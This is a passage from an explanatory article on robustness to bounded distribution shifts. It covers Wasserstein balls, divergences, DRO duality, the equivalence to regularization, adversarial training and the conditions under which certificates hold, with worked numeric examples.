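# Robustness to distribution shifts of bounded size, and why it fails beyond the chosen radius

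## How is the size of a distribution shift measured?

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a machine-learning model was trained on and that of the data it is used on. A shift can occur when a spam filter trained on last year's mail sorts this year's, or when software trained to read scans at one hospital is used at another. Models often lose accuracy when this happens. One way to prepare is to decide beforehand how large a shift the model should withstand. The designer picks a distance between probability distributions, fixes a radius, and trains or checks the model against every distribution within that radius of the training data. This set is called a ball, or an ambiguity set. The choice of distance matters because the same shift can be small under one distance and infinite under another.

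### What ordinary training controls

Suppose each example consists of an input $x$ (an email, a scan) and a label $y$ (spam or not, ill or healthy). A model $f$ turns the input into a prediction, and a loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ puts a number on the error: 0 for right and 1 for wrong, say, or the squared difference when the label is a quantity. Write $P$ for the training distribution, the probability distribution that generated the training data. The expected loss under $P$ is the average loss over everything $P$ can produce, with likelier examples counting for more:

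$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Nobody can compute this number, since nobody knows $P$ exactly. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), makes do with the $n$ examples at hand and looks for the model with the lowest average loss on them, $\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$. The user, meanwhile, cares about the expected loss under the deployment distribution $Q$, the one the model meets in use. The gap between what the user wants and what training measures has two parts:

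$$R_Q(f)-\hat R(f)=\big[R_P(f)-\hat R(f)\big]+\big[R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\big].$$

Classical learning theory bounds the first bracket, which tends to shrink as the training set grows. More data from $P$ does not reduce the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, includes the second bracket as an extra term beyond ordinary generalization error. Suppose a model has zero loss on every input that $P$ can produce, and we change its answers only on inputs that $P$ never produces. Its expected loss under $P$ is still zero, but its loss under $Q$ can be anything, and no amount of data from $P$ could distinguish the two models. Any guarantee about deployment therefore needs an assumption that ties $Q$ to $P$, such as "the distance from $P$ to $Q$ is at most $r$".

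### Changed inputs and changed rules

A distribution of labeled examples can change in its mix of inputs or in the relation between inputs and labels, and both kinds of change occur in income prediction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models to predict from US census records whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. In one experiment everybody came from California, but young people made up 80% of the training data and only 20% of the test data. This is covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points, and when the researchers decomposed this loss, they attributed none of it to a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

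In another experiment, the model's accuracy fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. The decomposition attributed 89% of the drop to conditional shift, a change in how the label depends on the input (many papers write "Y|X shift" or "concept shift"). Two people with the same recorded age, schooling and occupation have different chances of a high income in the two places.

The kind of shift depends partly on which variables the data include. When Liu and colleagues added one more census variable, ENG (ability to speak English), the drop in performance on Puerto Rico data shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of the apparent change in the rule had come from a factor that differed between the two places and was missing from the model's inputs.

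Conditional shift is also hard to measure when the inputs shift, because two rules can be compared at an input $x$ only if both distributions produce $x$. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that where $Q$ puts mass outside the range of $P$, the training-side relation of label to input is arbitrary, so an average of the difference between the two rules is arbitrary too. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the rules only on a region that both distributions share. Chen and Xia use a different remedy, based on a coupling.

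### Moving earth

If $P$ and $Q$ are two piles of sand with the same total mass, a plan for turning the first into the second specifies how much sand to move from each spot to each other spot. Each plan has a total, found by multiplying the mass of sand in each move by how far it travels and adding up the results. The smallest total over all plans is the distance between the piles, which computer scientists call the earth mover's distance.

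The mathematical name for such a plan is a coupling. A coupling $\gamma$ of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution over pairs $(Z,Z')$ in which $Z$ by itself follows $P$ and $Z'$ by itself follows $Q$. The two conditions ensure that the plan uses up exactly the first pile and builds exactly the second. With $\Gamma(P,Q)$ for the set of all couplings and $d$ for the distance between individual points, the Wasserstein distance of order 1 is

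$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_\gamma\,[d(Z,Z')].$$

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, define the whole family in the same way. For any order $p\ge 1$,

$$W_p(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)}\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma\,[d(Z,Z')^p]\big)^{1/p}.$$

At order 2 every move enters squared, so a long haul costs more than many short ones that add up to the same length. As $p$ grows the longest move dominates, and in the limit only that move counts:

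$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}_\gamma\, d(Z,Z').$$

The essential supremum is the largest distance that any positive amount of mass travels. Kuhn and colleagues point out that it does not depend on how much mass travels that far.

For example, suppose half of the training data lie at 0 on a line and half at 1. Shift A moves every point right by 0.1, so the deployment data lie at 0.1 and 1.1. Shift B moves 1% of all the data from 1 to 11 and leaves the rest in place.

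For shift A, the obvious plan moves 0 to 0.1 and 1 to 1.1, an average distance of 0.1. Another plan moves 0 to 1.1 and 1 to 0.1, an average of (1.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1. Because plans can differ like this, the definition uses the one with the smallest average. Every grain travels 0.1 under the first plan, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.1 at every order.

For shift B, the order-1 distance is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, the same as for shift A. The order-2 distance is $\sqrt{0.01\times 10^2}=1$. In general, the order-$p$ distance is $10\times 0.01^{1/p}$, which is about 3.2 at order 4 and approaches 10 as $p$ grows. At order infinity the distance is 10, and it would still be 10 if only one grain in a billion moved that far.

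A ball of radius 0.1 around the training data thus contains both shifts at order 1 but only shift A at order 2 or infinity. The distance between any two distributions never decreases as the order rises, so at equal radius the order-infinity ball is the smallest and the order-1 ball the largest.

Chen and Xia also use the coupling to repair the definition of conditional shift. In shift A, no deployment input coincides with any training input, so the two rules can't be compared at the same input. They take the best plan for moving the inputs, which pairs 0 with 0.1 and 1 with 1.1, measure how far apart the label distributions are within each pair, and average over the pairs. They add an entropy penalty to the transport cost, which makes the best plan unique. However, if the training rule itself changes between 0 and 0.1, the measured conditional shift includes some of that variation.

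### From distance to loss

A distance between distributions is useful here only if it limits the change in expected loss. The Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the most the loss can change per unit of movement in its input, links distance to loss. Formally, $|\ell(z)-\ell(z')|\le L\,d(z,z')$ for all pairs of examples $z$ and $z'$, where $\ell(z)$ now stands for the loss of a fixed model on $z$.

The argument takes three lines. Choose any coupling of $P$ and $Q$. The difference in expected loss equals the average, over the coupled pairs, of $\ell(Z')-\ell(Z)$, and for each pair this is at most $L$ times the distance between the two points. So the whole difference is at most $L$ times the average distance, and since this holds for every plan it holds for the cheapest:

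$$|R_Q(f)-R_P(f)|\le L\cdot W_1(P,Q).$$

Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the stronger statement that nothing better is possible with the same information. The order-1 distance equals the largest difference in average, between $P$ and $Q$, that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can show:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(g)\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[g]-\mathbb{E}_P[g]\big).$$

If the functions may be $L$ times as steep, the right side becomes $L\cdot W_1$. In the example, a loss equal to the position $x$ has slope 1. Its average is 0.5 on the training data and 0.6 under either shift, so both shifts raise the average loss by exactly 0.1, the most the bound allows.

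With other losses, the two shifts have different effects. If the loss is capped at 2, shift B raises the average by only 0.01, while shift A still raises it by 0.1. If the loss is $x^2$, which gets steeper further from zero, shift A raises the average from 0.5 to 0.61 and shift B raises it to 1.70. The bound holds in all these cases, but for $x^2$ the constant has to be as large as the steepest slope that the data reach, which is 2.2 for shift A and 22 for shift B. A small order-1 distance is therefore reassuring only if the loss stays moderately flat far from the training data. The 0-or-1 error of a classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it jumps at the boundary between two classes.

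Chen and Xia extend the bound to shifts in the rule. They show that the loss under $Q$ exceeds the loss under $P$ by at most a constant times the distance the inputs move, plus another constant times the conditional shift between paired points. The first constant is the steepness of the model times the steepness of the loss in the prediction, and it can be large. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the loss alone contributes a factor of 100 when predicted probabilities are kept between 0.01 and 0.99.

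### Why not a divergence?

Statistics has older measures of difference, and two of them turn up constantly in this literature. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_B|P(B)-Q(B)|.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is the average, under $Q$, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities,

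$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big],$$

and it is infinite as soon as $Q$ gives positive probability to something that $P$ rules out. Neither formula contains the distance $d$ between points. Applied to the two shifts, they give the following.

| Measure | Shift A: everything moves by 0.1 | Shift B: 1% moves by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
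| Wasserstein, order infinity | 0.1 | 10 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.01 |
| Kullback–Leibler, $Q$ from $P$ | infinite | infinite |

The divergence is infinite in both columns because both shifts produce inputs that never occurred in training, and it would be infinite even if every point had moved by only a millionth. Total variation reaches its maximum of 1 for shift A, since the event "the point lies at 0.1 or 1.1" has probability 1 under $Q$ and 0 under $P$. For shift B it is 0.01, and it would still be 0.01 if the 1% of the mass that moved had gone to eleven million instead of eleven. Swapping the arguments of the divergence does not help much, because $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is still infinite for shift A and is about 0.01 for shift B wherever the 1% ends up.

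*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives a two-dimensional example of the same behavior. One distribution is spread along a vertical line segment and the other along a parallel copy at horizontal distance $\theta$. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, so it shrinks to zero as the segments approach each other. Total variation stays at 1 and the divergence stays infinite until the segments coincide.

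Training data are a finite list of points, and every distribution at finite Kullback–Leibler divergence from that list puts all its probability on the same points. A divergence ball around the training data, whatever its radius, therefore contains only reweightings of examples the designer already has. For this reason, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, reject divergences when the deployment data lie outside the range of the training data.

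Sometimes, though, the concern is reweighting itself. If the young and old groups in the California experiment keep their internal make-up but their split changes from 80–20 to 20–80, total variation is 0.6 and the divergence is about 0.83, both usable numbers. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss also changes by at most the total variation. In shift B, such a loss cannot rise by more than one percentage point, however far the stray mass has moved. So for a classifier's error rate, the 0.01 in the table is informative, but the 1 for shift A is useless.

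### A cap on every input, or on the average

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error, usually bounds the change to each input rather than the shift in the distribution. Under such a pointwise bound, each input $x$ may become any $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$. The permitted $x'$ form a ball in the input space, and its shape depends on the norm. For digital images with color values stored as integers from 0 to 255, a bound of 8/255 under the maximum norm lets every value change by up to eight levels, independently of the others. Under the Euclidean norm, the bound limits all the changes combined, so a large change in one pixel leaves less room for changes in the rest.

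A pointwise bound looks like a different kind of object from a ball of distributions, but it coincides with the ball of order infinity. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) contains a proof of the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\|w\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(z+w)\Big]=\sup_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell(z)].$$

If an adversary moves each point by at most $\varepsilon$ to wherever the loss is highest, the average loss equals the highest expected loss over all distributions within order-infinity Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. This is because moving every point by at most $\varepsilon$ yields a distribution in that ball, and every distribution in the ball can be reached from the original by a transport plan that moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$. Training against a pointwise bound is therefore a special case of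 training against a ball of distributions.

An order-1 bound limits only the average change, so an adversary can leave some inputs alone and change others a lot. It can therefore allow a much larger drop in accuracy than a pointwise bound of the same radius. Suppose a classifier gets every image right, and each image must change by 10/255 before the answer flips. Under a pointwise bound of 8/255, accuracy stays at 100%. Under an order-1 ball of radius 8/255, the adversary can change 80% of the images by the full 10/255 and leave the rest alone, so accuracy drops to 20%. At order 2 with the same radius, the adversary can change 64% of the images, so accuracy drops to 36%.

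The adversary can also replace some images entirely. No two images are more than 1 apart in the maximum norm, so a radius of 8/255 allows about 3% of the images to be replaced with arbitrary ones at order 1, and about one in a thousand at order 2. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) use this flexibility to build attacks that change images near the decision boundary only slightly and reserve larger changes for images further away. They suggest treating the order as controlling how flexibly the changes can be distributed across images, and the norm as controlling how flexibly they can be distributed across pixels. A radius therefore means little unless both the order and the norm are known.

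### The distance underneath

All of these quantities depend on the distance $d$ between individual examples, which the designer also has to choose. For example, each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small color images, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Brightening an image evenly by a tenth of the full range hardly changes what a person sees in it, but moves it a Euclidean distance of about 5.5. That is nearly nine times the largest Euclidean budget (10/16) for which Bai and colleagues plot their approximation of the worst-case loss.

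Kumar and colleagues therefore measure such changes by the setting of the transformation. For a color shift, the setting is the factors that multiply the red, green and blue channels. The distance from one image to another is the size of the smallest setting that turns the first into the second, or infinite if no setting does. Under this measure, an image stays close to the original after a strong color shift but is infinitely far from it after a little random pixel noise.

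The transport cost must also cover changes to labels. Bai and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both make this cost infinite, so examples can move but must keep their labels. This is sensible for small changes to photographs, since a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. It has odd effects elsewhere, because any shift that changes the overall share of each label lies outside every ball, however large the radius. The age reversal in California, a textbook covariate shift, almost certainly changes the share of high earners, which would put it at infinite distance.

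Kumar and colleagues call the shifts inside their balls "covariate shifts", using the term in their own sense to mean that an example's input changes but its label does not. Such a shift can still change the relation between input and label. For example, if every example at 0 is labeled "no" and every example at 1 is labeled "yes", the two groups can swap positions. Each example then keeps its label and moves a distance of 1, but inputs at 0 are now labeled "yes" and inputs at 1 are labeled "no".

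## How is a model trained against every distribution in a ball?

Once the designer has picked a distance and a radius, training can aim at the worst distribution in the ball instead of at the training data alone. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) means choosing the model with the lowest worst-case loss:

$$\min_f\ \sup_{Q:\,W_p(\hat P,Q)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell_f(z)].$$

Here $\hat P$ is the empirical distribution, which puts probability $1/n$ on each of the $n$ training examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, and $\ell_f(z)$ is the loss of model $f$ on example $z$. The inner problem is to find the distribution in the ball on which a given model has the highest expected loss. The outer problem is to choose the model that makes this highest loss as small as possible. Because the model is chosen before the distribution, a single model has to handle every distribution in the ball. At radius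 zero the ball contains only $\hat P$, and the problem is ordinary ERM.

### Where the problem comes from

The survey by Kuhn and colleagues traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Soyster proposed a method without probabilities, which is to list the values the uncertain quantities might take and choose the decision with the best worst-case result over that list. This approach, called robust optimization, can lead to very cautious decisions because rare values count as much as common ones. The phrase "distributional robustness" comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who used it in 1981 for methods that resist outliers.

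Early DRO research mostly followed Scarf and described the set of distributions by moments such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets always include some implausible members, however much data the designer has. But a ball around the data can shrink to a single distribution. The first papers on such balls assumed that only finitely many outcomes were possible. Later papers extended the theory to continuous outcomes, including *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015), Blanchet and Murthy (2019), and Gao and Kleywegt (2023).

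Much of this work addressed sampling error rather than deployment. The decision that looks best on one sample tends to do worse on new data from the same source, because it did well partly by luck. Optimization researchers call this the optimizer's curse. A ball large enough to contain the training distribution $P$ guards against it. But the formula does not depend on why $Q$ differs from $\hat P$, so the method also applies to distribution shift.

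### Putting a price on movement

The inner problem looks hard because even a tiny ball contains infinitely many distributions, including continuous ones. Even checking whether a given distribution is in the ball can be intractable. For example, no known algorithm computes the distance between a uniform distribution on a high-dimensional cube and a distribution on just two points in polynomial time (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*).

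Duality avoids this by replacing the search over distributions with a search over a single number. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive the result for balls around the data, and Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, gives a shorter version that also allows training examples with unequal weights. The argument below is for order 1 and a fixed model with loss $\ell(z)$.

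Each training example holds a share $1/n$ of the mass, which a transport plan may spread over several places. Let $Q_i$ be the distribution of destinations for example $z_i$. The worst-case loss is then the solution to a budget problem:

$$\sup_{Q_1,\dots,Q_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[\ell(Z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[d(Z,z_i)]\le r.$$

Now charge a price $g\ge 0$ for every unit of distance. A plan within the budget pays at most $gr$ in total, so adding $gr$ and subtracting the actual charge cannot make its score smaller. The average loss under any such plan is therefore at most

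$$gr+\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[\ell(Z)-g\,d(Z,z_i)\big].$$

With the charge in place we can drop the budget, which was the only thing linking the examples to one another. Each one becomes a separate problem with a simple solution: send all of its mass to the point where the loss, net of the charge, is highest. This gives an upper bound for every price, and the best bound comes from the price that makes it smallest. The duality theorem says that this best bound is exact:

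$$\sup_{W_1(\hat P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{g\ge 0}\Big\{gr+\frac1n\sum_{i}\sup_{z}\big[\ell(z)-g\,d(z,z_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

To see why no gap remains, let $V(r)$ be the worst-case loss at radius $r$. Take two plans with transport costs $r_1$ and $r_2$, and apply each to half of the mass. The mixture's transport cost and loss are the averages of those of the two plans. So $V$ is concave, and at any positive radius $r$ some straight line touches its graph from above. If that line has slope $g$, then $V(s)\le V(r)+g(s-r)$ for every other radius $s$, so no plan can have a net score above $V(r)-gr$. Adding back $gr$ gives exactly $V(r)$.

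By the same argument, the Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises when the radius grows slightly. For order $p$, $r^p$ replaces $r$ and $d^p$ replaces $d$ in the formula.

Suppose a classifier gets four training examples right, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The examples lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 from the nearest point where the answer changes. With a radius of 0.1, they can move by 0.1 on average, or 0.4 in total. The worst case comes from moving the closest examples first. Moving the first two uses 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 is enough to move a quarter of the third example's weight. The worst-case error rate is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.25)/4, or 56.25%.

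The dual gives the same value without referring to plans. An example at distance $m$ from an error contributes $1-gm$ if that is positive and zero otherwise.

| Price $g$ | Budget term $gr$ | Average net loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.531 | 0.656 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is lowest when the penalty per unit of distance is 2.5. The gain from an error then outweighs the penalty for any move shorter than 0.4, and the two are exactly equal for the third example.

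### The worst distribution, if there is one

In this example, the worst distribution sits on five points. Two examples have moved, one has stayed, and the third example has split between its old place and a new one. In general, if any distribution attains the worst case, then one on at most $n+1$ points does. According to the tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues, earlier proofs needed $n+3$ points and then $n+2$. For many losses, a designer can compute such a distribution and use it as a stress test to see which examples move, and where.

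However, the ball may not contain a worst distribution. Suppose there is a single training point at 0, the loss is zero up to 1 and then rises with slope 1, and the radius is 0.1. Moving 1% of the mass to 10 uses the whole radius and gives an expected loss of 0.09. Moving 0.1% to 100 also uses the whole radius and gives 0.099. Moving even less mass even further brings the expected loss arbitrarily close to 0.1, but no distribution in the ball reaches it. The dual still gives the correct worst-case value, 0.1. If inputs above 2 are impossible, a worst distribution does exist. It moves 5% of the mass to 2 and has an expected loss of 0.05, half the worst-case value without that limit.

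With a loss of $x^2$, an order-1 ball around this point has an infinite worst-case loss at every positive radius. Moving 1% of the mass to 10 gives an expected loss of 1, moving 0.1% to 100 gives 10, and continuing this way increases the loss without limit. The dual is also infinite, because $x^2-g|x|$ has no maximum for any $g$. Using squared error on unbounded data therefore requires a ball of order 2 or higher, which penalizes long moves more heavily.

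### When the answer is ordinary regularization

Practitioners have long added a penalty on the size of a model's weights to the training loss to discourage overfitting. For some models, DRO is equivalent to adding this penalty.

Suppose the loss is convex in the example (its graph never bends downward), every point of the space is a possible example, and the ball has order 1. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss. At a price below $L$, a long enough move in the steepest direction gains more than it costs, and the gain has no limit, so the dual expression is infinite. At a price of $L$ or more, no move pays, and the highest net loss reachable from $z_i$ is $\ell(z_i)$ itself. The best price is therefore $L$, and

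$$\sup_{W_1(\hat P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\frac1n\sum_i\ell(z_i)+rL.$$

Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality already gave the right side as an upper bound. For convex losses on an unrestricted space, it is the exact answer.

Take a regression line through the origin with slope $w$ and absolute loss $|wx-y|$, and let the ball allow both inputs and labels to move, with Euclidean distance in the plane. The loss is the larger of two linear functions, $wx-y$ and $y-wx$. Guo shows that for the maximum of several linear functions, $L$ is the length of the longest slope vector. Here the two vectors are $(w,-1)$ and $(-w,1)$, and both have length $\sqrt{w^2+1}$. Training against the ball thus means minimizing

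$$\frac1n\sum_i|wx_i-y_i|+r\sqrt{w^2+1}.$$

With a radius of 0.1, the penalty is $0.1\times\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, for a slope of 3 and $0.1\times\sqrt2$, or about 0.14, for a slope of 1. Training picks the steeper line only if its average error on the training data is at least about 0.17 lower. The steeper line has the larger penalty because the most damaging move takes a point away from the line at a right angle, and one unit of that movement adds 3.16 to the vertical error when the slope is 3 but only 1.41 when the slope is 1.

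If labels cannot move, the penalty becomes $0.1\,|w|$, which is 0.3 and 0.1 for the same two lines. With several inputs, the penalty depends on how the designer measures distance between input vectors. Euclidean distance replaces $|w|$ with the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The maximum norm lets every input shift by the full amount at once, so it replaces $|w|$ with the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso, a regression method that tends to set many weights to zero. For squared error and an order-2 ball, training minimizes the square root of the mean squared error plus $r$ times the norm of the weights.

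The same holds for two standard linear classifiers, logistic regression and the support vector machine. Kuhn and colleagues prove that DRO with an order-1 ball and fixed labels adds exactly $r$ times a norm of the weights to the average loss. Training a logistic regression with such a penalty therefore solves a DRO problem whose radius is the penalty weight. If the ball also allows labels to flip, with a finite distance between opposite labels, the problem no longer reduces to this penalty. It becomes a larger optimization problem, but it is still convex and standard software can solve it.

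A larger radius does not make these problems harder to solve. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that for losses built from linear pieces, the worst-case loss can often be found by solving a linear program. The program's size depends on the number of examples and pieces, and the radius is only a coefficient. But for some convex losses, even computing $L$ is NP-hard. For a neural network, the loss is not convex in the input, so the formula with $rL$ is again an upper bound, and often a loose one.

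### A radius that changes nothing

A penalty influences training only if it differs between models, and in the newsvendor problem it is the same for all of them. A newsvendor orders $q$ papers in the morning before knowing the day's demand $D$. Suppose each unsold paper costs 1 and each missed sale costs 3. As demand increases, the loss falls at rate 1 until demand reaches $q$, then rises at rate 3. The steepest slope is 3 for every $q$, so the worst-case loss over an order-1 ball of radius $r$ is the average loss on past demand plus $3r$.

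A radius of 10 newspapers adds exactly 30 to the worst-case loss of every possible order, so the best order is still enough to meet demand on 75% of past days. A radius of 1,000 would not change it either. The worst case in this ball is a minute chance of enormous demand, where every order loses 3 for each further newspaper demanded, so guarding against it gives the newsvendor no reason to prefer one order to another. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who credit Vishal Gupta with the observation, suggest that it may explain why plain ERM does surprisingly well on problems of this kind. It also means that neither a low worst-case loss nor a large radius shows that DRO has changed a decision.

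The effect of the ball depends on its order. In an order-infinity ball of radius 10, each past demand can rise or fall by up to 10. Assume that no past demand was below 10, so that none becomes negative. For a recorded demand $D$, the worst loss is the larger of $3(D+10-q)$ and $q-D+10$. This equals the ordinary loss of a newsvendor who ordered $q-5$ papers, plus 15. The best order quantity is therefore five papers higher than without the ball. With a radius of 20, it would be ten higher.

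### Fixing the price instead of the radius

For neural networks, the dual still holds but is hard to use. Each training step would have to find the best price, and for each price the highest net loss reachable from every example, on a surface with many peaks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make the problem manageable by giving up control of the radius. They fix the price $g$ in advance and train the network's weights $\theta$ to minimize

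$$\frac1n\sum_i\ \sup_{z}\big[\ell(\theta;z)-g\,c(z,z_i)\big].$$

The term $gr$ drops out because it is constant when $g$ is fixed. The cost $c$ is typically the squared Euclidean distance between the inputs, with an infinite cost for changing a label.

Training repeats two operations. The algorithm first draws an example and changes its input by gradient ascent, taking small steps from the original in the direction that most increases the loss minus the penalty for moving the input. It then updates the weights with an ordinary gradient step computed on the altered example. This is the correct gradient for the whole objective, because at the peak a small change in the input has no first-order effect on the loss minus the penalty. Sinha and colleagues take 15 ascent steps per example in their experiments, and training takes five to ten times as long as ERM.

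The radius is known only after training. It is the average transport cost of the moves that the ascent finds for the finished model. A higher penalty on transport gives shorter moves and therefore a smaller radius. The same computation also gives a robustness certificate for the trained network.

All this depends on gradient ascent reaching the highest point of the net loss, which requires a smooth loss. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, and take half the squared distance as the cost, so that the slope of the charge changes by exactly $g$ per unit. If $g$ is greater than $M$, the charge bends the net loss down more than the loss can bend it up. The net loss then curves downward everywhere, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly from any starting point.

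Below that threshold the ascent can fail completely. Take the loss $1-\cos z$, for which $M$ is 1, and a training example at 0. With a penalty weight of 2, the net loss $1-\cos z-z^2$ has its only peak at 0, so the example correctly stays where it is. With a penalty weight of 0.5, there are two equal peaks, near 1.9 and −1.9, where the net loss is about 0.42. The example lies at the bottom of the dip between them, where the slope is zero, so an ascent that starts there never moves and returns a net loss of zero.

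The requirement that $g$ exceed $M$ also keeps the radius moderate. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, which is $g$ times the distance moved. An example therefore moves a distance equal to the slope of the loss divided by $g$, which is less than the slope divided by $M$. An example can move far only where the loss is steep but nearly straight. A larger radius requires a smaller $g$, and once $g$ falls below $M$, the algorithm still runs but is only a heuristic.

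Many neural networks do not satisfy the condition at any penalty weight. Their basic unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. Its slope jumps at zero, so the loss has no finite $M$, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst input for networks of such units is NP-hard. They instead use the ELU, whose slope changes continuously. In their experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the net loss at the chosen penalty weight was concave for 98% of the training images.

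A smaller experiment shows how the training changes a classifier's decision boundary. The data are points in the plane, labeled by whether they lie inside or outside a circle, with an empty band around the circle. About 70% of the points lie inside, so the easiest way to cause many errors is to push inner points outward. Robust training therefore produced a boundary further out than ERM did. The boundary was nearly circular with ELUs but lopsided with ReLUs, for which the theory offers no guarantee.

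### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the charge with a hard cap. Each input may move by at most $\varepsilon$, and the model trains on the worst input within reach:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta;x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

Sinha and colleagues credit this formula to Madry and colleagues, who observed that several earlier training procedures were in effect attempts to solve it. The formula is the DRO problem with $p=\infty$, $r=\varepsilon$ and fixed labels, because a pointwise bound describes the same set of distributions as a ball of order infinity.

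The tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues shows that the multiplier drops out of the dual as the order grows without limit. The examples no longer share a budget for movement, and each can instead move up to a fixed cap. With a cap of 0.1, only the first of the classifier's four examples above can move far enough to be misclassified, so the worst-case error rate is 25% instead of 56.25%.

For a linear classifier, the difference is visible in the training objective. A support vector machine has the loss $\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x)$, with labels of 1 and −1, so an example that is far enough on the correct side contributes nothing. An order-1 ball adds $r\|w\|$ to the average of these losses. (The norm is Euclidean here, as is the distance.) Under a pointwise bound the same term goes inside the maximum:

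$$\frac1n\sum_i\max\big(0,\ 1-y_i\,w^\top x_i+\varepsilon\|w\|\big).$$

If every example has more than enough margin, the pointwise penalty vanishes and the worst-case loss is zero. The order-1 penalty remains, because some of the probability mass can always move far enough to incur a loss.

For neural networks, finding the inner maximum again requires a search. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. It treats the loss as linear in the input and, under the maximum norm, changes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projected gradient method takes many smaller steps. If a step leaves the permitted region, the method returns to the nearest point inside it.

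Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst input. A penalty that grows with the square of the distance can make the objective concave, but a hard limit on distance leaves the loss within that limit unchanged, including any local maxima. The search may stop at one of the lower maxima and report a loss smaller than the true worst case. A network can therefore resist every perturbation found during training and still fail on others of the same size.

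## What is guaranteed while the shift stays inside the radius?

Training against a ball does not guarantee anything by itself, because the search for bad inputs may have missed the worst ones. A guarantee needs a separate argument about the finished model, and it has a conditional form:

$$W(P,Q)\le r\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_Q(f)\ \le\ \sup_{Q':\,W(P,Q')\le r}R_{Q'}(f).$$

If the deployment distribution lies in the ball, the model's expected loss on it is, by definition, at most the worst-case loss over the ball. The hard part is computing that worst-case loss or proving an upper bound on it, which is called a certificate. The guarantee can still be weak. If the worst-case error rate is 60%, for example, the model may be wrong more often than right even when the shift stays inside the radius.

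### What the implication rests on

The guarantee requires a distance that suits the shift and a valid radius, meaning that the distance from $P$ to $Q$ is at most $r$. The training data cannot establish that the radius is valid, since they contain no information about $Q$. A certificate computed from a sample also needs an allowance for sampling error, because a ball around the training examples differs from a ball around $P$.

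The loss in the formula should be the one the user cares about. Users care about errors, but classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. A bound on cross-entropy does give a crude bound on errors. A misclassified example has a probability of at most 1/2 on the right label, so its cross-entropy is at least 0.69, and the error rate is at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69. A certified cross-entropy of 0.2 therefore limits errors to 29%, while 0.7 gives a bound above 100%, which doesn't limit errors.

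Finally, the bound has to cover the whole ball. An attack finds one bad distribution in the ball, so the three quantities line up as follows:

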